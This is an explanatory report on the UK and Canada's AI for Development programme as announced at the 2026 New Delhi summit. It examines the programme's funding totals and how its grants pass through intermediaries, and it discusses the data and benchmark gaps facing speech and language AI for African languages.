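# The UK's AI for Development initiatives announced at the 2026 India AI Impact Summit

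## What the UK and Canada announced in New Delhi

Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D) is an aid programme through which the United Kingdom and Canada fund AI research, policy work and software in Africa and Asia. In February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the UK government announced support for three AI4D projects. The announcement first appeared in *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), a government press release of 16 February, the day the summit opened. Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, led the British delegation, and most of the release covers their wider work on trade with India and investment in British AI, and their visits to Delhi and Bengaluru. AI4D appears in a few lines of the body and in a note for editors at the end.

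The Asia AI4D Observatory is a research and policy network for South and Southeast Asia, run by the think tank LIRNEasia and three other non-profits. Over three years, it plans to compare countries' progress, collect examples of AI in use and advise governments (LIRNEasia, 2026).

The Masakhane African Languages Hub pays for data, AI models and tools in African languages. It grew out of a volunteer research community that began in 2019. The UK government expects the hub to make AI usable in 40 languages and benefit up to 700 million people.

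The African Compute Initiative, called the "AI4D Compute Hub" in the British release, is a computing cluster for the University of Cape Town. Its computers are wired together so they can share one large job. African researchers and developers would use the cluster to build and train models.

Compute means the processing power, storage and networking needed to train and run AI models. Most of the processing happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), expensive chips that do many simple calculations at once. A dataset is an organised collection of examples from which a model learns. For a speech system in Hausa, it might be hours of recordings with matching transcripts.

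AI4D uses the phrase "responsible AI" throughout its publications. The International Development Research Centre (IDRC), the Canadian public body that co-funds the programme, defines it in *Artificial Intelligence for Development* as making and using AI systems that are "safe, inclusive, rights-based and sustainable". IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* (2023) used the adjectives "ethical, inclusive and sustainable". Both lists describe aspirations, and each adjective needs its own test before anyone can tell whether a project meets it.

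### What the speakers said on the Friday

The government published its release four days before Lammy spoke. According to the release, he was due to join a panel on languages on Friday 20 February and announce new UK support for the Languages Hub. The release described the other two projects as "being announced", without naming a speaker or occasion.

The Digital Watch Observatory's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* (2026) records the panel. Lammy announced all three projects himself. Two other announcements were not in the release. Lammy said that four more start-ups would get support through a partnership with the foundation of the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. One of them, in Morocco, makes voice interfaces for rural people who read little. Chenai Chair, who directs the Languages Hub, then announced LINGUA Africa, a call for proposals with Microsoft and the Gates Foundation.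 Whitehead's *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (2026) reports that the call had selected 26 projects by August.

Software produced the transcript, which has errors such as "Masakani" for Masakhane and "Chagipiti" for ChatGPT. It begins in the middle of one of Lammy's sentences. He gives no sum for any of the three projects in the surviving text, though he may have done so in the missing part.

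The language figures also differ. The release gave a figure of 40, Lammy said "more than 40", and Chair said 50 languages and a billion people. Chair was describing the goal of the whole Hub, which has several funders, so the smaller British figures may cover only the share that the UK backs, though nobody on the panel said so. Lammy called the Cape Town cluster Africa's first dedicated public-sector cluster for AI. Julie Delahanty, IDRC's president, called it the first dedicated high-performance computing cluster for public institutions in Africa. Hers is a broader claim, since universities used such machines for physics and weather long before they used them for AI. She was more careful about the cluster's effects, saying "we hope" it would remove the barriers that African researchers face.

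Ankur Vora of the Gates Foundation gave the panel the economic case for spending aid budgets on this work. He argued that companies build models for English and Mandarin because those markets are profitable, and that they have no such reason to serve smaller languages, so funders have to pay for the missing work as a public good. Shekar Sivasubramanian runs the Indian organisation Wadhwani AI, which collects children's speech in local languages through a tool that helps them learn to read aloud. He argued that people readily adopt a tool when they get something useful from it, but see only a burden when they are just asked for data. Vora's argument therefore justifies spending public money on language data, but it doesn't show that anyone will use the results.

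### Who pays and who does the work

The British money comes from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). It counts as official development assistance (ODA), meaning government aid that meets international rules, chiefly that its main purpose is the welfare and economic development of poorer countries. According to Bond (2025), the network of British aid charities, the government has decided to cut ODA from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027.

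IDRC, not the FCDO, awards the grants. FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), the first annual review of the programme's present phase, calls IDRC the "Delivery Unit". IDRC draws up business plans and budgets. A management group from the two organisations meets every quarter to review them, and an executive committee with one senior official from each side gives final approval. IDRC then makes grants to universities and non-profits, checks their budgets and spending, and follows their progress. Some grantees, including the Languages Hub, make grants of their own, so British money can pass through IDRC and then the Hub before it reaches the people who record speech or build a tool.

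"In partnership with Canada" therefore describes a division of labour more than an equal split of the cost. By the review's figures, the FCDO provides about five-sixths of the money, while IDRC provides the rest and runs the programme. For the Asian work, each funder pays in full for its own budget lines, so a project no longer needs financial approval from both.

Under this arrangement, Canadian research-security policy can also affect who is eligible to work on projects that the UK announces in Asia. Canada bars its research funders from supporting researchers affiliated with listed organisations, and the review recorded a risk that this would limit IDRC's grants to some institutions in the Indo-Pacific. In April 2025, IDRC was still studying how many researchers the rule would affect.

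IDRC and the FCDO also coordinate with the Gates Foundation and Germany's development ministry through a looser group, the AI4D Funders Collaborative. Lammy's list of partners in New Delhi also included Japan, Sweden and the philanthropic organisation Community Jameel. These funders align their plans and sometimes pay for a project together, but they have no common budget, and Lammy's list does not show how much each has paid.

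### How the programme got here

The timeline on the website of AI4D begins with an IDRC white paper of 2018. The programme itself is two years younger.

- 2020: IDRC and Sida, Sweden's aid agency, launched AI4D Africa with CAD20 million over five years. It supported three policy research hubs, three university AI laboratories and nearly 100 local innovations.
- November 2023: the UK relaunched the programme with Canada at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with £38 million of its own. AI News (2023) had reported the plan in September, when the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, presented it during the UN General Assembly. The goals in the UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023) included AI for the 700 million speakers of 46 African languages, at least eight university laboratories, and sound AI regulation in at least ten countries.
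- April 2024: the second phase formally began. It runs until 31 March 2029.
- June 2024: at the G7 summit in Italy the UK added £20 million to extend the programme to Asia, as the UK government's *Funding commitments show UK as force for global good* (2024) records.
- October 2025: in Cape Town, in response to an AI initiative of the G20, the UK announced the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, which pays for trials of whether AI tools work, and an African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace at the University of Cape Town.

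The safety hub is a research laboratory. It shares a university and a funder with the Compute Initiative, a machine for many laboratories to use, so the two are easy to confuse.

Official counts also differ between documents. The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* describes the safety hub as the programme's twelfth laboratory, but the FCDO had already counted twelve in its review six months earlier. The number of African languages fell from 46 at Bletchley Park to 40 in New Delhi, while the number of people who stood to benefit stayed at 700 million. These discrepancies may not mean that anything went wrong, but they suggest that the round numbers in press releases should be treated as approximate.

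Bletchley Park was also the first summit in the series that led to New Delhi. Seoul followed in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. techUK (2026), the British technology trade association, noted that New Delhi was the first host in a developing economy. The summits' names roughly reflect how the agenda changed, from AI Safety in 2023 to AI Action in Paris and AI Impact in New Delhi. Bletchley Park was mainly about the dangers of the most capable models. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes New Delhi as a decisive turn from hazards towards spreading the technology's benefits, and Nachiappan (2026), in *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit*, credits Indian diplomacy with recasting AI governance as a matter of access and of the Global South's place in it. The voluntary pledge that leading AI companies signed in New Delhi fits that reading, since one of its two central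 commitments is to share anonymised data on how people use AI, as evidence for policy on jobs and skills.

In 2026 AI4D was still doing roughly what it had promised in 2023, but the focus of the summits had moved closer to its work. Cleverly and his partners launched the British programme at the 2023 safety summit, where computing power and language data for African developers were a side topic. The New Delhi meeting still covered safety, and IDRC (2026) listed a session there to launch a network for AI safety research in the Global South.

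### Questions to put to the announcement

The £58 million that the release gives as the UK's contribution to AI4D combines £38 million from 2023 with £20 million from 2024, so none of it is new. The Languages Hub also predates the New Delhi summit. *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* (Cheney, 2025) reported a pledge at the Paris summit from a group that included British and Canadian donors, with Masakhane already in talks to become the hub. By January 2026 the Hub was inviting proposals, with the FCDO and IDRC among its backers, according to *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (HapaKenya, 2026). The government did not say whether the "new UK support" announced in February was an extra grant or an existing one.

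Plans for shared computing were also under way by April 2025, when the FCDO's review mentioned co-funding for "a new compute initiative". That June, IDRC's *Addressing the global AI challenge* (2025) announced CAD1.5 million for compute. The Observatory is the most likely to be new, because consultants were still scoping the Asian work in early 2025 and LIRNEasia dates the launch to February 2026.

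The release gives a total for the programme but no figure for any single project. A news agency report published by ThePrint the same day, *Delhi summit 'important moment' to unlock full benefits of AI* (2026), gives a different total of "more than 100 million pounds". IDRC values the whole programme, including the Canadian share, at more than CAD100 million, so someone may have mixed up the currencies.

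All three projects still have work to do, and they can fail in different ways. The Cape Town cluster needs hardware, reliable power and staff who can keep it running. The Languages Hub needs speakers who agree to contribute and developers who turn the results into something people want. The Observatory needs officials' attention, which is scarce, because a comparison of national AI policies does little good until an official acts on it.

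Aid agencies distinguish an output, such as a dataset or a working cluster, from an outcome, the change that the output is supposed to cause, such as a better law or health advice that a patient can follow. All three projects could produce their outputs on time and still change very little. The 700 million figure is the number of people who speak the languages, not an estimate of how many will use a tool.

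Finally, the grants are temporary. The Observatory has three years of funding, the second phase closes in March 2029, and British aid is due to shrink well before then. AI4D has already lost the support of the US aid agency USAID, which joined the UK at Bletchley Park and was helping to pay for the compute plans until Washington began dismantling it in early 2025. Chair told the New Delhi panel that Masakhane's founders had worked without funding, and that she hopes businesses will grow out of the Hub's open models and data. The Cape Town cluster, by contrast, has no history of running on volunteer work, and it will need electricity and replacement chips whether or not anyone renews the grant.

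## Working out what the £58 million pays for

The British government used the figure of £58 million twice in its February press release, with different meanings. In the body, it described the three projects as part of "the £58 million AI for Development (AI4D) programme", which sounds like AI4D's whole budget. In the notes for editors, it gave £58 million as the UK's contribution alone. Canada also pays into AI4D, so the two statements can't both be exact. The notes fit the earlier announcements better, because the UK's pledges of 2023 and 2024 add up to £58 million.

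The published budgets of the Observatory, the Languages Hub and the Compute Initiative total roughly £14.5 million, including some money from other funders. That is a quarter of the headline figure, so the £58 million is not the cost of these three initiatives on either reading.

A large part of the £58 million described as "contributed" had probably not yet been paid in February 2026, but was promised for the years to 2029. By April 2025, a year into the second phase, the FCDO had paid out £6,455,678, about an eighth of its budget for the programme. It will have paid more since.

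### Why the published totals disagree

Funders and journalists have put AI4D's value at anything from CAD70 million to more than £100 million. Their figures are from different dates, are in different currencies, and do not all cover the same funders. The highest comes from *Delhi Summit 'Important Moment' To Unlock Full Benefits Of AI*, a report by the Press Trust of India, a news agency, published by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026).

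The Canadian documents are the most useful here because they give each country's share. IDRC's *Combatting inequality with safe, responsible AI in the Indo-Pacific region* breaks the 2024 expansion into CAD34.7 million from the UK and CAD6.9 million from IDRC. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) valued the partnership at CAD67 million before the expansion and CAD108 million after it. However, the University of Cape Town's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026) describes AI4D as a "£58 million co-funded partnership" between the two countries.

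| Date | Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | UK government | £80 million | Planned spending by the UK, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and African partners |
| November 2023 | UK government | £38 million | The UK's part of the £80 million |
| November 2023 | IDRC | Nearly CAD70 million | The FCDO–IDRC partnership, with CAD11.2 million from IDRC |
| June 2024 | UK government | £20 million | UK money for the expansion into Asia |
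| June 2024 | IDRC | CAD100 million | The partnership after the expansion |
| June 2024 | Prime Minister of Canada | CAD108 million | The partnership after the expansion |
| April 2025 | FCDO | £53 million | The FCDO's budget for the second phase |
| April 2025 | FCDO | £63.6 million | The same budget plus IDRC's money |
| June 2025 | IDRC | CAD110 million | The FCDO–IDRC partnership |
| February 2026 | UK government | £58 million | The UK's contribution (notes) or the programme (body) |
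| February 2026 | ETV Bharat, from Press Trust of India | More than £100 million | The programme, with no funders named |
| March 2026 | University of Cape Town | £58 million | A partnership that the UK and Canada fund together |

The £80 million covered a wider group of funders, and IDRC valued the same collaboration at CAD130 million over five years. IDRC itself paid CAD11.2 million, or about £6.4 million, into its partnership with the FCDO, so most of the £42 million that did not come from Britain must have come from other funders. The British announcement did not break down that £42 million. No single body held the £80 million as a budget, and the drop from £80 million to £58 million does not mean that the programme shrank.

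The Canadian totals grew mostly because of the expansion into Asia. The expansion's CAD41.6 million and the Prime Minister's CAD67 million add up to CAD108.6 million, which IDRC evidently rounded up to CAD110 million in 2025. IDRC's CAD100 million figure looks like a loose rounding, or perhaps a sum that left out IDRC's own CAD6.9 million.

The FCDO's £63.6 million and the Canadian CAD108 million appear to be the same pot of money, because IDRC's share of each is almost identical. IDRC's two payments, CAD11.2 million and CAD6.9 million, make up 16.8% of the Canadian total. In the FCDO's review, IDRC's share is £10.6 million out of £63.6 million, or 16.7%. These percentages can be compared without choosing an exchange rate.

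The Canadian figures support the FCDO's figure of £53 million rather than the advertised £58 million. If the UK were contributing £58 million alongside IDRC's £10.6 million, the total would be £68.6 million and IDRC's share would fall to 15.5%. The remaining £5 million of the advertised British money is unaccounted for.

The gap seems to date from 2023. The FCDO's £53 million less the £20 million for Asia leaves £33 million for the work that ministers had announced at £38 million. The Canadian figures give a similar result, since CAD67 million less IDRC's share leaves CAD55.8 million from Britain, or about £32 million. The FCDO may have kept £5 million for related work that it pays for directly, or it may have trimmed the budget between the press release and the final agreement. The published figures don't show which. ICTworks, a website about technology in aid work, was still using the £53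 million figure in 2026.

The University of Cape Town probably took its £58 million from the body of the British release, where the figure appears to be a total for the whole programme. If a pound buys CAD1.86, the Canadian total of CAD108 million also converts to £58 million. This coincidence could mislead a careful reader, because a Canadian official could get the British figure just by converting the Canadian total.

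The "more than £100 million" in the Press Trust of India report may come from confusing pounds with Canadian dollars. Or somebody may have added the £80 million collaboration of 2023 to the £20 million expansion of 2024, which makes exactly £100 million, or a little more with IDRC's share of the expansion. The rest of the agency's wording closely follows the British release, but the version in ETV Bharat includes a remark by Narayan that the published release lacks, so the reporter may have had an earlier draft or a separate briefing. In that case, the higher figure could be an official count of every funder's money. This is a guess, and the figure is not a reliable measure of Britain's contribution.

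A few smaller differences remain. In June 2025, IDRC gave Canada's commitment as CAD16 million, about CAD2 million less than the total of its two earlier payments. A preview version of the programme's website lists "£60 M" as committed, which AI4D could have rounded from either £58 million or £63.6 million.

### What the three projects cost

IDRC publishes budgets for two of the three projects. IDRC's *Asia AI4D Observatory* lists CAD2,998,300 and its *Africa Compute Initiative* lists CAD8,373,900, each over 36 months. The best available figure for the Languages Hub is an £8 million joint investment with the Gates Foundation, recorded in the FCDO's 2025 review.

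The Canadian budgets are converted here at CAD1.75 to the pound, based on the timeline on AI4D's *About* page, which equates £20 million with CAD35 million for the 2024 expansion. A rate from February 2026 would suit the announcement better, but the choice makes little difference. At CAD1.85 to the pound, the two grants together cost £6.1 million instead of £6.5 million.

| Project | Published budget | In pounds, at CAD1.75 | Compared with £58 million |
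|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory | CAD2,998,300 | £1.7 million | 3% |
| Compute Initiative | CAD8,373,900 | £4.8 million | 8% |
| Languages Hub | £8 million | £8.0 million | 14% |
| All three | | £14.5 million | 25% |

Not all the money in these budgets is British. The FCDO did not say how much of the £8 million came from the Gates Foundation. IDRC describes the Compute Initiative as part of both AI4D and a separate project with USAID, but does not say how much American money, if any, is left in the budget. The programme's overall ratio of British to Canadian money may not apply to the Observatory, because each funder pays in full for its own budget lines.

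If the UK pays five-sixths of the cost of the Observatory and the Compute Initiative, the same share as for the whole programme, and half of the £8 million for languages, its share of the three projects would be roughly £9.4 million, or about a sixth of the £58 million. The real figure could be higher, since the "new UK support" for the Languages Hub may have come on top of the £8 million.

The language money could also be counted twice. In February 2025 Cheney reported that the same group of donors had committed $10 million to African languages. In 2023 the British government treated £80 million as equal to $100 million. At that rate $10 million is exactly £8 million, so the two figures are probably the same money.

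The grants differ a lot in scale. The Observatory has about CAD1 million a year for four organisations, or about £140,000 each if they share it equally. It receives only 7% of the CAD41.6 million that the UK and Canada set aside for the Indo-Pacific. IDRC listed postgraduate training, computing power, open datasets and support for innovators among the other uses for that money. The Compute Initiative's grant, at about £1.6 million a year, is large by AI4D's standards. In the programme's first year, the FCDO and IDRC together spent £7.5 million on 34 projects and all their overheads, an average of roughly £220,000 per project. Many of those projects had only just started, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the relative size of the Cape Town grant.

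The rest of the money has to cover many other projects. By April 2025, AI4D's African work included university laboratories in 11 countries, policy hubs in Senegal, Kenya and South Africa, and research networks on food, health and gender. It was also funding health networks in South Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. IDRC staff were planning to help Jacaranda Health expand PROMPTS, its AI tool for sorting health messages by urgency, to more countries.

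### How much of it was new

Both halves of the £58 million come from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. The Labour government that sent Lammy to New Delhi inherited them and chose to keep them while it was cutting the aid budget.

The aims also predated the summit. Besides its goal for African languages, the UK government promised in November 2023 to fund innovators to build models with African data and "home-grown skills and computing power". The 2024 expansion added responsible AI governance in Asia. Anyone who had read those two announcements could have predicted what all three projects would be about, but not who would run them.

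The Languages Hub has the weakest claim to be a new initiative. The FCDO had already recorded the joint investment in April 2025. The Hub's January call for proposals, which HapaKenya reported five weeks before the summit, named Google.org and the Gates Foundation as backers alongside the FCDO and IDRC. TechAfrica News (2026) listed the same funders two days later. Both outlets were evidently working from the Hub's own announcement, so they count as one source, but the Hub receives the money and should know who provides it.

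The Compute Initiative falls somewhere in between. The CAD1.5 million that IDRC set aside for computing in June 2025 would cover less than a fifth of the Cape Town budget, and IDRC did not say that the money was for Cape Town. The new detail in the February release was the host, the University of Cape Town. The university published an account on 26 March and aimed to have the cluster running within 12 months, which suggests that the grant itself was recent.

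The Observatory remains the best candidate for a new grant, and LIRNEasia was still doing preliminary research for it in July 2026, five months after the launch. But the grant comes from money that ministers announced in 2024. IDRC's guide to the highlights of its summit programme also mentions no new sum.

In fairness, governments usually commit a total to an aid programme first and choose the recipients later. In 2023 nobody could sensibly have named the right host for a computing cluster or the right think tank for an Asian observatory. Officials first had to consult people, compare proposals and check the applicants' finances. Each grant is therefore real news for its recipients, even though the total stays the same.

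The announcements of autumn 2025 followed this pattern, with the funders spending the programme's money as they had said they would. The UK government presented the AI Evidence Alliance as a new £2.75 million initiative, with IDRC and Community Jameel as partners. IDRC (2025) presented the African safety hub as an addition to AI4D's existing network of laboratories.

The FCDO's budget also gives it a reason to keep making grants. After the first year it had about £46.5 million left for the remaining four, so it needs to spend an average of £11.6 million a year, nearly double its first-year spending. A programme on schedule would therefore make a series of new grants in 2025 and 2026.

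The February release gave a programme total alongside three projects but left out the projects' budgets, which could lead readers to assume that the total pays for those three projects alone. The omission also makes double counting easy, because anyone who adds up the British announcements of £38 million, £20 million and £58 million gets £116 million, twice the UK's stated contribution. Listing the value of each grant would have prevented both mistakes.

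### Following a pound to a grantee

The FCDO pays its money to IDRC, and its review gives the split for the year from April 2024 to March 2025. Research and dissemination took 86.0% of the British money, programme delivery 4.9% and indirect costs 9.1%. Applied to the £6.46 million the FCDO had paid out, those shares come to about £5.55 million, £320,000 and £590,000.

Programme delivery means staff and travel. Indirect costs are general expenses, such as offices and accounting, that an organisation can't assign to any one project. Together they account for 14p of each pound, taken out before grantees receive any money.

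Grantees don't receive all of the remaining 86p either, because the research line also covers outside consultants, scoping studies and events where grantees share what they have learned. The FCDO says most of the research money went directly to grants, but doesn't give the proportion.

In return for its share, IDRC examines each applicant's finances and management before signing a contract, adjusts the timing of payments to the risks it finds, and limits the daily rates that people can charge. The FCDO would otherwise have to do this itself for dozens of universities and non-profits, in countries where IDRC already has contacts from the first phase.

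The first-year split may change in later years. The FCDO describes that year as mainly one of building the programme, with staff designing projects and finding partners. Later grants should need less of that work, and a single large purchase of GPUs needs fewer staff per pound than many small research grants do. Indirect costs might not fall as a share of spending, because funders often set them as a fixed percentage.

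How the money is passed on after it reaches IDRC depends on the project. The University of Cape Town can spend its grant directly on servers, storage and the four technical staff it plans to hire. IDRC and the FCDO are also paying for a study of how African researchers use the cluster, but the university says that this money comes through the Mozilla Foundation, the American non-profit behind the Firefox browser.

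The Languages Hub passes money on to other organisations, which adds a second round of running costs. The FCDO's percentages go only as far as IDRC, so they do not show how large these costs are. If the Hub also used 14% for delivery and overheads, at most 74p of the original pound would reach the team that records speech or builds a dataset. Some of that would go on the team's own overheads, such as rent and accounting.

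Some of these layers exist because small organisations can struggle to manage large grants. In 2025 the FCDO and IDRC were worried that a sudden increase in funding for computing and languages would overwhelm the relatively few African institutions able to manage it. IDRC was therefore considering larger intermediaries, which would receive the funds and help local groups strengthen their financial management. An intermediary would take a further share of the money, but some of the smaller groups might not pass IDRC's checks without one.

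## Making AI work in African languages

Most of the Languages Hub's work is meant to make up for missing data. Language models learn from text, and most African languages have very little text online. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi et al., 2026) counted 53 African languages with an active Wikipedia. Together they have less than 5% of the encyclopedia's 65 million articles, while German alone has 4.6%. The African share is even smaller in FineWeb2, a collection of web pages that developers use to train models in languages other than English. Russian makes up 13.3% of its documents, and all the African languages together make up less than 0.5%. Among the African languages, Arabic dialects, Afrikaans and Swahili have the most text.

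Models tend to do better in languages with more text to learn from. In *AfroBench* (2023), a set of tests for African languages, models did best in Swahili, which had 2.4 gigabytes of text, and worst in Wolof, which had 5 megabytes.

Transcribed speech is even scarcer, although many people would rather talk to a machine than type, and some can't read. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper was originally trained on 680,000 hours of audio. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5.4 of those hours were in Swahili, Africa's most widely spoken indigenous language.

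There are also few tests of how well AI models handle African languages. FLORES-200, a set of translated sentences on which several other tests depend, covers 57 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. For the others, a developer often can't find out how well a model performs without paying someone to write a test. The language non-profit CLEAR Global also found errors in some existing test data during a project that ran from 2024 to 2026.

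### How large the gap to English is

On written exam questions, the best models do almost as well in the bigger African languages as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives results on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge, as a percentage of each model's own English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. In October 2025, the best Yoruba result Anthropic listed for any of its models was 78.9%. The two tables use different versions of the test, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is too large to attribute to translation.

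Other tests and cheaper models show wider gaps.

| Test | Model | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU (exam questions) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 100 | Swahili 99.2, Yoruba 98.5 |
| Global-MMLU | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 100 | Swahili 94.0, Yoruba 87.0 |
| AfrIFact (checking claims) | GPT-5.2 | 97.5 | 81.9, average of ten |
| AfroBench-Lite (seven tasks) | GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0, average of 14 |
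| AfroBench-Lite | Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 52.6, average of 14 |

The Claude figures are relative to English, while the others are plain scores, so the rows aren't comparable. GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 are also older than the Claude models, and their successors probably do better.

GPT-4.1's average combines very different results across tasks. Azime and colleagues report that it was almost as good at recognising what a user wanted in African languages (84.4) as in English (87.8), but in mathematics it scored only 59.9, compared with 82.4 in English. Gemma 3, which anyone can download and run, scored about a third lower in African languages than in English. That matters for a clinic or small company that can't afford the best commercial models or doesn't want to send patients' data abroad.

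The amount of text available in a language doesn't fully explain how well models perform in it either. In *AfrIFact* (2026), which tests whether models can check claims about culture and news, GPT-5.2 scored 79.2 in Wolof and 71.2 in Swahili when given the evidence, even though Wolof has less text available.

A high average score can also hide a serious mistake. Cheney reports that a team in South Africa building a chatbot to advise girls and young women about HIV found that language models didn't recognise a common local word for a sexually transmitted disease in men. An exam-style test probably wouldn't include that word, but a user who asked about it might have received the wrong advice.

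### Measuring speech recognition

Developers usually score speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the software's output with a reference, a transcript that a person has made of the same recording, and count three kinds of mistake:

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

Suppose a nurse says "give the child two tablets after food", and the software writes "give a child tablets after the food". It has substituted "a" for "the", deleted "two" and inserted an extra "the". The reference has seven words, so the error rate is 3 ÷ 7, or 43%. Only the missing "two" is dangerous, but the formula counts all three mistakes equally. The rate can also exceed 100%, because the software can insert any number of extra words.

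The largest recent comparison is *PazaBench*, by Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft's research laboratory in Nairobi. It tested 52 publicly available speech models on 39 African languages. The best models had a median word error rate of 32% to 34%, which means they got about one word in three wrong. The rate for Whisper's large version 3 was 98%, so it was useless in a typical language on the list without further training. The study didn't test English, so it doesn't show how these rates compare with those for English. The most accurate models were also slow. A much smaller model from the same family ran about 85 times faster than one of them, but its error rate was 54%.

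These figures probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. In *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026) recorded a word error rate of 79% for Yoruba, but an error rate of only 31% for characters and 15% for features of individual sounds. The word error rate is higher because one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong, and many African languages express in one long word what English expresses in several. But small errors can still matter in a language like Yoruba, where a difference in tone alone can turn "husband" into "hoe", and tone was among the things the models got wrong most often.

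### Building a speech dataset

Most remedies for a poor speech model begin with more recordings, and the team collecting them must first choose a language. A large language offers more potential users, but a small one may have no data at all. The team must then choose among dialects. Chenai Chair told the New Delhi panel that the Shona she speaks in Harare differs from the Shona of another Zimbabwean city, according to the Digital Watch Observatory. A dataset labelled "Shona" but recorded only in Harare could produce a model that scores well on the dataset's own test but fails elsewhere. The choice of language can also be political. In an interview, Chair warned that favouring some languages could worsen existing tensions within a country (Chair, 2026, *Linguistic Diversity*).

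Next, the team has to find speakers, either by advertising online or by going through local organisations and village leaders. Advertising online is quick but tends to attract people who are young, urban and already connected, so the model will work best for them. In villages, Chair said, the headman may have to approve the work, and patriarchal norms can keep women from taking part. She also pointed to a University of Ghana and Google project that records people with non-standard speech, whom an ordinary collection would miss.

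The team must decide whether to ask speakers for consent to one project or to any future use, including commercial use. Broad consent makes the data more useful, but a speaker may not understand that a recording made for a farming app could later help a company imitate voices or a government monitor calls. Once other people have copied the data and trained models on it, withdrawing consent has little effect.

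Pay involves a similar trade-off. Paying per recording gives people a reason to rush, while relying on volunteers may exclude people who can't afford to work unpaid. Paying only for recordings that pass a check reduces rushing, if the rules are clear and the checkers don't reject people for their accents.

The main choice in recording speech is whether people read aloud or talk naturally. Read speech is cheaper to collect because the transcript already exists, but people don't talk to a phone the way they read aloud. Nahabwe and colleagues trained four models on 50 hours of read Afrikaans and got error rates of 2% to 4%. With 100 hours of conversational Bemba, a language of Zambia, the same models still had error rates of 36% to 42%. The languages differ too, so the style of speech isn't the only cause. Recordings can also be too clean. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan developer, added noise to its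 Kinyarwanda recordings and reduced some to telephone quality so that its model would cope with real calls.

Transcribers then need rules for spelling, for tone marks and for speakers who switch languages mid-sentence, which is normal in much of Africa. CLEAR Global describes a case involving about 140 hours of Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, in which extra data hardly improved the model. Some recordings had no text. Letters such as ũ were encoded in two ways that look identical on screen but that computers process as different text, and undocumented tags for pauses appeared in the middle of sentences.

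Checking every recording costs money, but checking only a sample lets errors through. Sunbird AI removed 7,000 mislabelled examples from a Kinyarwanda collection of about 263,000. Judging quality takes more than one checker. When linguists rated machine-written sentences for another CLEAR Global project, the scores sometimes depended more on the rater than on the model that wrote the sentence.

The team should settle the licence before recording starts, because the consent form has to match it. If the terms are vague, careful researchers will avoid the data, but less careful ones will use it anyway.

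Finally, developers train a model on most of the recordings and test it on the rest. The test should use different speakers, because a model may do well only on voices it was trained on. Test recordings can also end up in the huge datasets companies use to train their models. Nahabwe and colleagues left two models out of their Kinyarwanda comparison because those models had already been trained on the dataset. Even without these problems, a good test result is weak evidence that a model will work in a noisy clinic, so the last test should take place where people will use the tool.

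### How many hours are enough

CLEAR Global brought together experiments in which its partners trained speech models on increasing amounts of data. For the languages with good recordings, it used an error rate below 10% as a rough target.

| Language | Hours of speech | Model | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 100 | Whisper large v3 | 10.9% |
| Kinyarwanda | 200 | Whisper large v3 | 9.8% |
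| Kinyarwanda | 250 | Wav2Vec2-BERT | 10.9% |
| Kinyarwanda | 500 | Wav2Vec2-BERT | 9.6% |
| Swahili | 200 | Wav2Vec2-BERT | 9.7% |
| Swahili | 400 | Wav2Vec2-BERT | 8.8% |
| Zulu | 250 | Wav2Vec2-BERT | 16.3% |
| Kikuyu | about 140 | Wav2Vec2-BERT | 25.2% |
| Fulani | 120 | MMS | 40% |

100 to 200 hours of good recordings were enough to bring the right model close to the target, and doubling the data after that removed only about a tenth of the remaining errors. With poor recordings, as in Kikuyu and Fulani, the models fell far short. CLEAR Global thinks the higher error rate for Zulu, where the data was better, reflects the complexity of its sound system.

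From all its data points, CLEAR Global estimated that each doubling of the data cuts the error rate by 19.2%. At that rate, a model that makes errors in 20% of words after 50 hours of data would make errors in about 16% after 100 hours and 13% after 200. Halving the error rate would take about nine and a half times as much data. The organisation offers the estimate only as an illustration because it is based on few languages, and the Kinyarwanda and Swahili results above improved only about half as fast.

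Other studies make it hard to name one number of hours for all languages. In *Nufo*, Keli, Sanogo and colleagues (2026) assembled 174 hours of recordings in Ewe, which is spoken in Ghana and Togo. This was the largest such collection they knew of, but their best model still got 38% of words wrong. The choice of model can matter as much as the number of hours. With 200 hours of Luganda, Nahabwe and colleagues found that a small version of Whisper had an error rate of 20% and Meta's MMS had one of 43%, although MMS had been far better with a single hour.

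A funder with money for 1,000 hours would therefore usually do more good by collecting 200 high-quality hours in each of five languages than by collecting all 1,000 in one. The same results are also a reason to spend some of the budget on checkers, even if that means collecting fewer hours.

Synthetic speech won't remove the need for recorded human speech. When CLEAR Global and its partners generated synthetic speech in Dholuo and Chichewa, two of the languages that most needed it, speech recognition improved by only around 6%. The resulting models were still too poor for practical use.

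Funders can't cover every language because of the likely cost. Zameer Brey of the Gates Foundation told Cheney in 2025 that about 40 African languages would need $50 million over four years, or $1.25 million per language. At that price, 2,000 languages would cost $2.5 billion.

### The Hub and its calls for proposals

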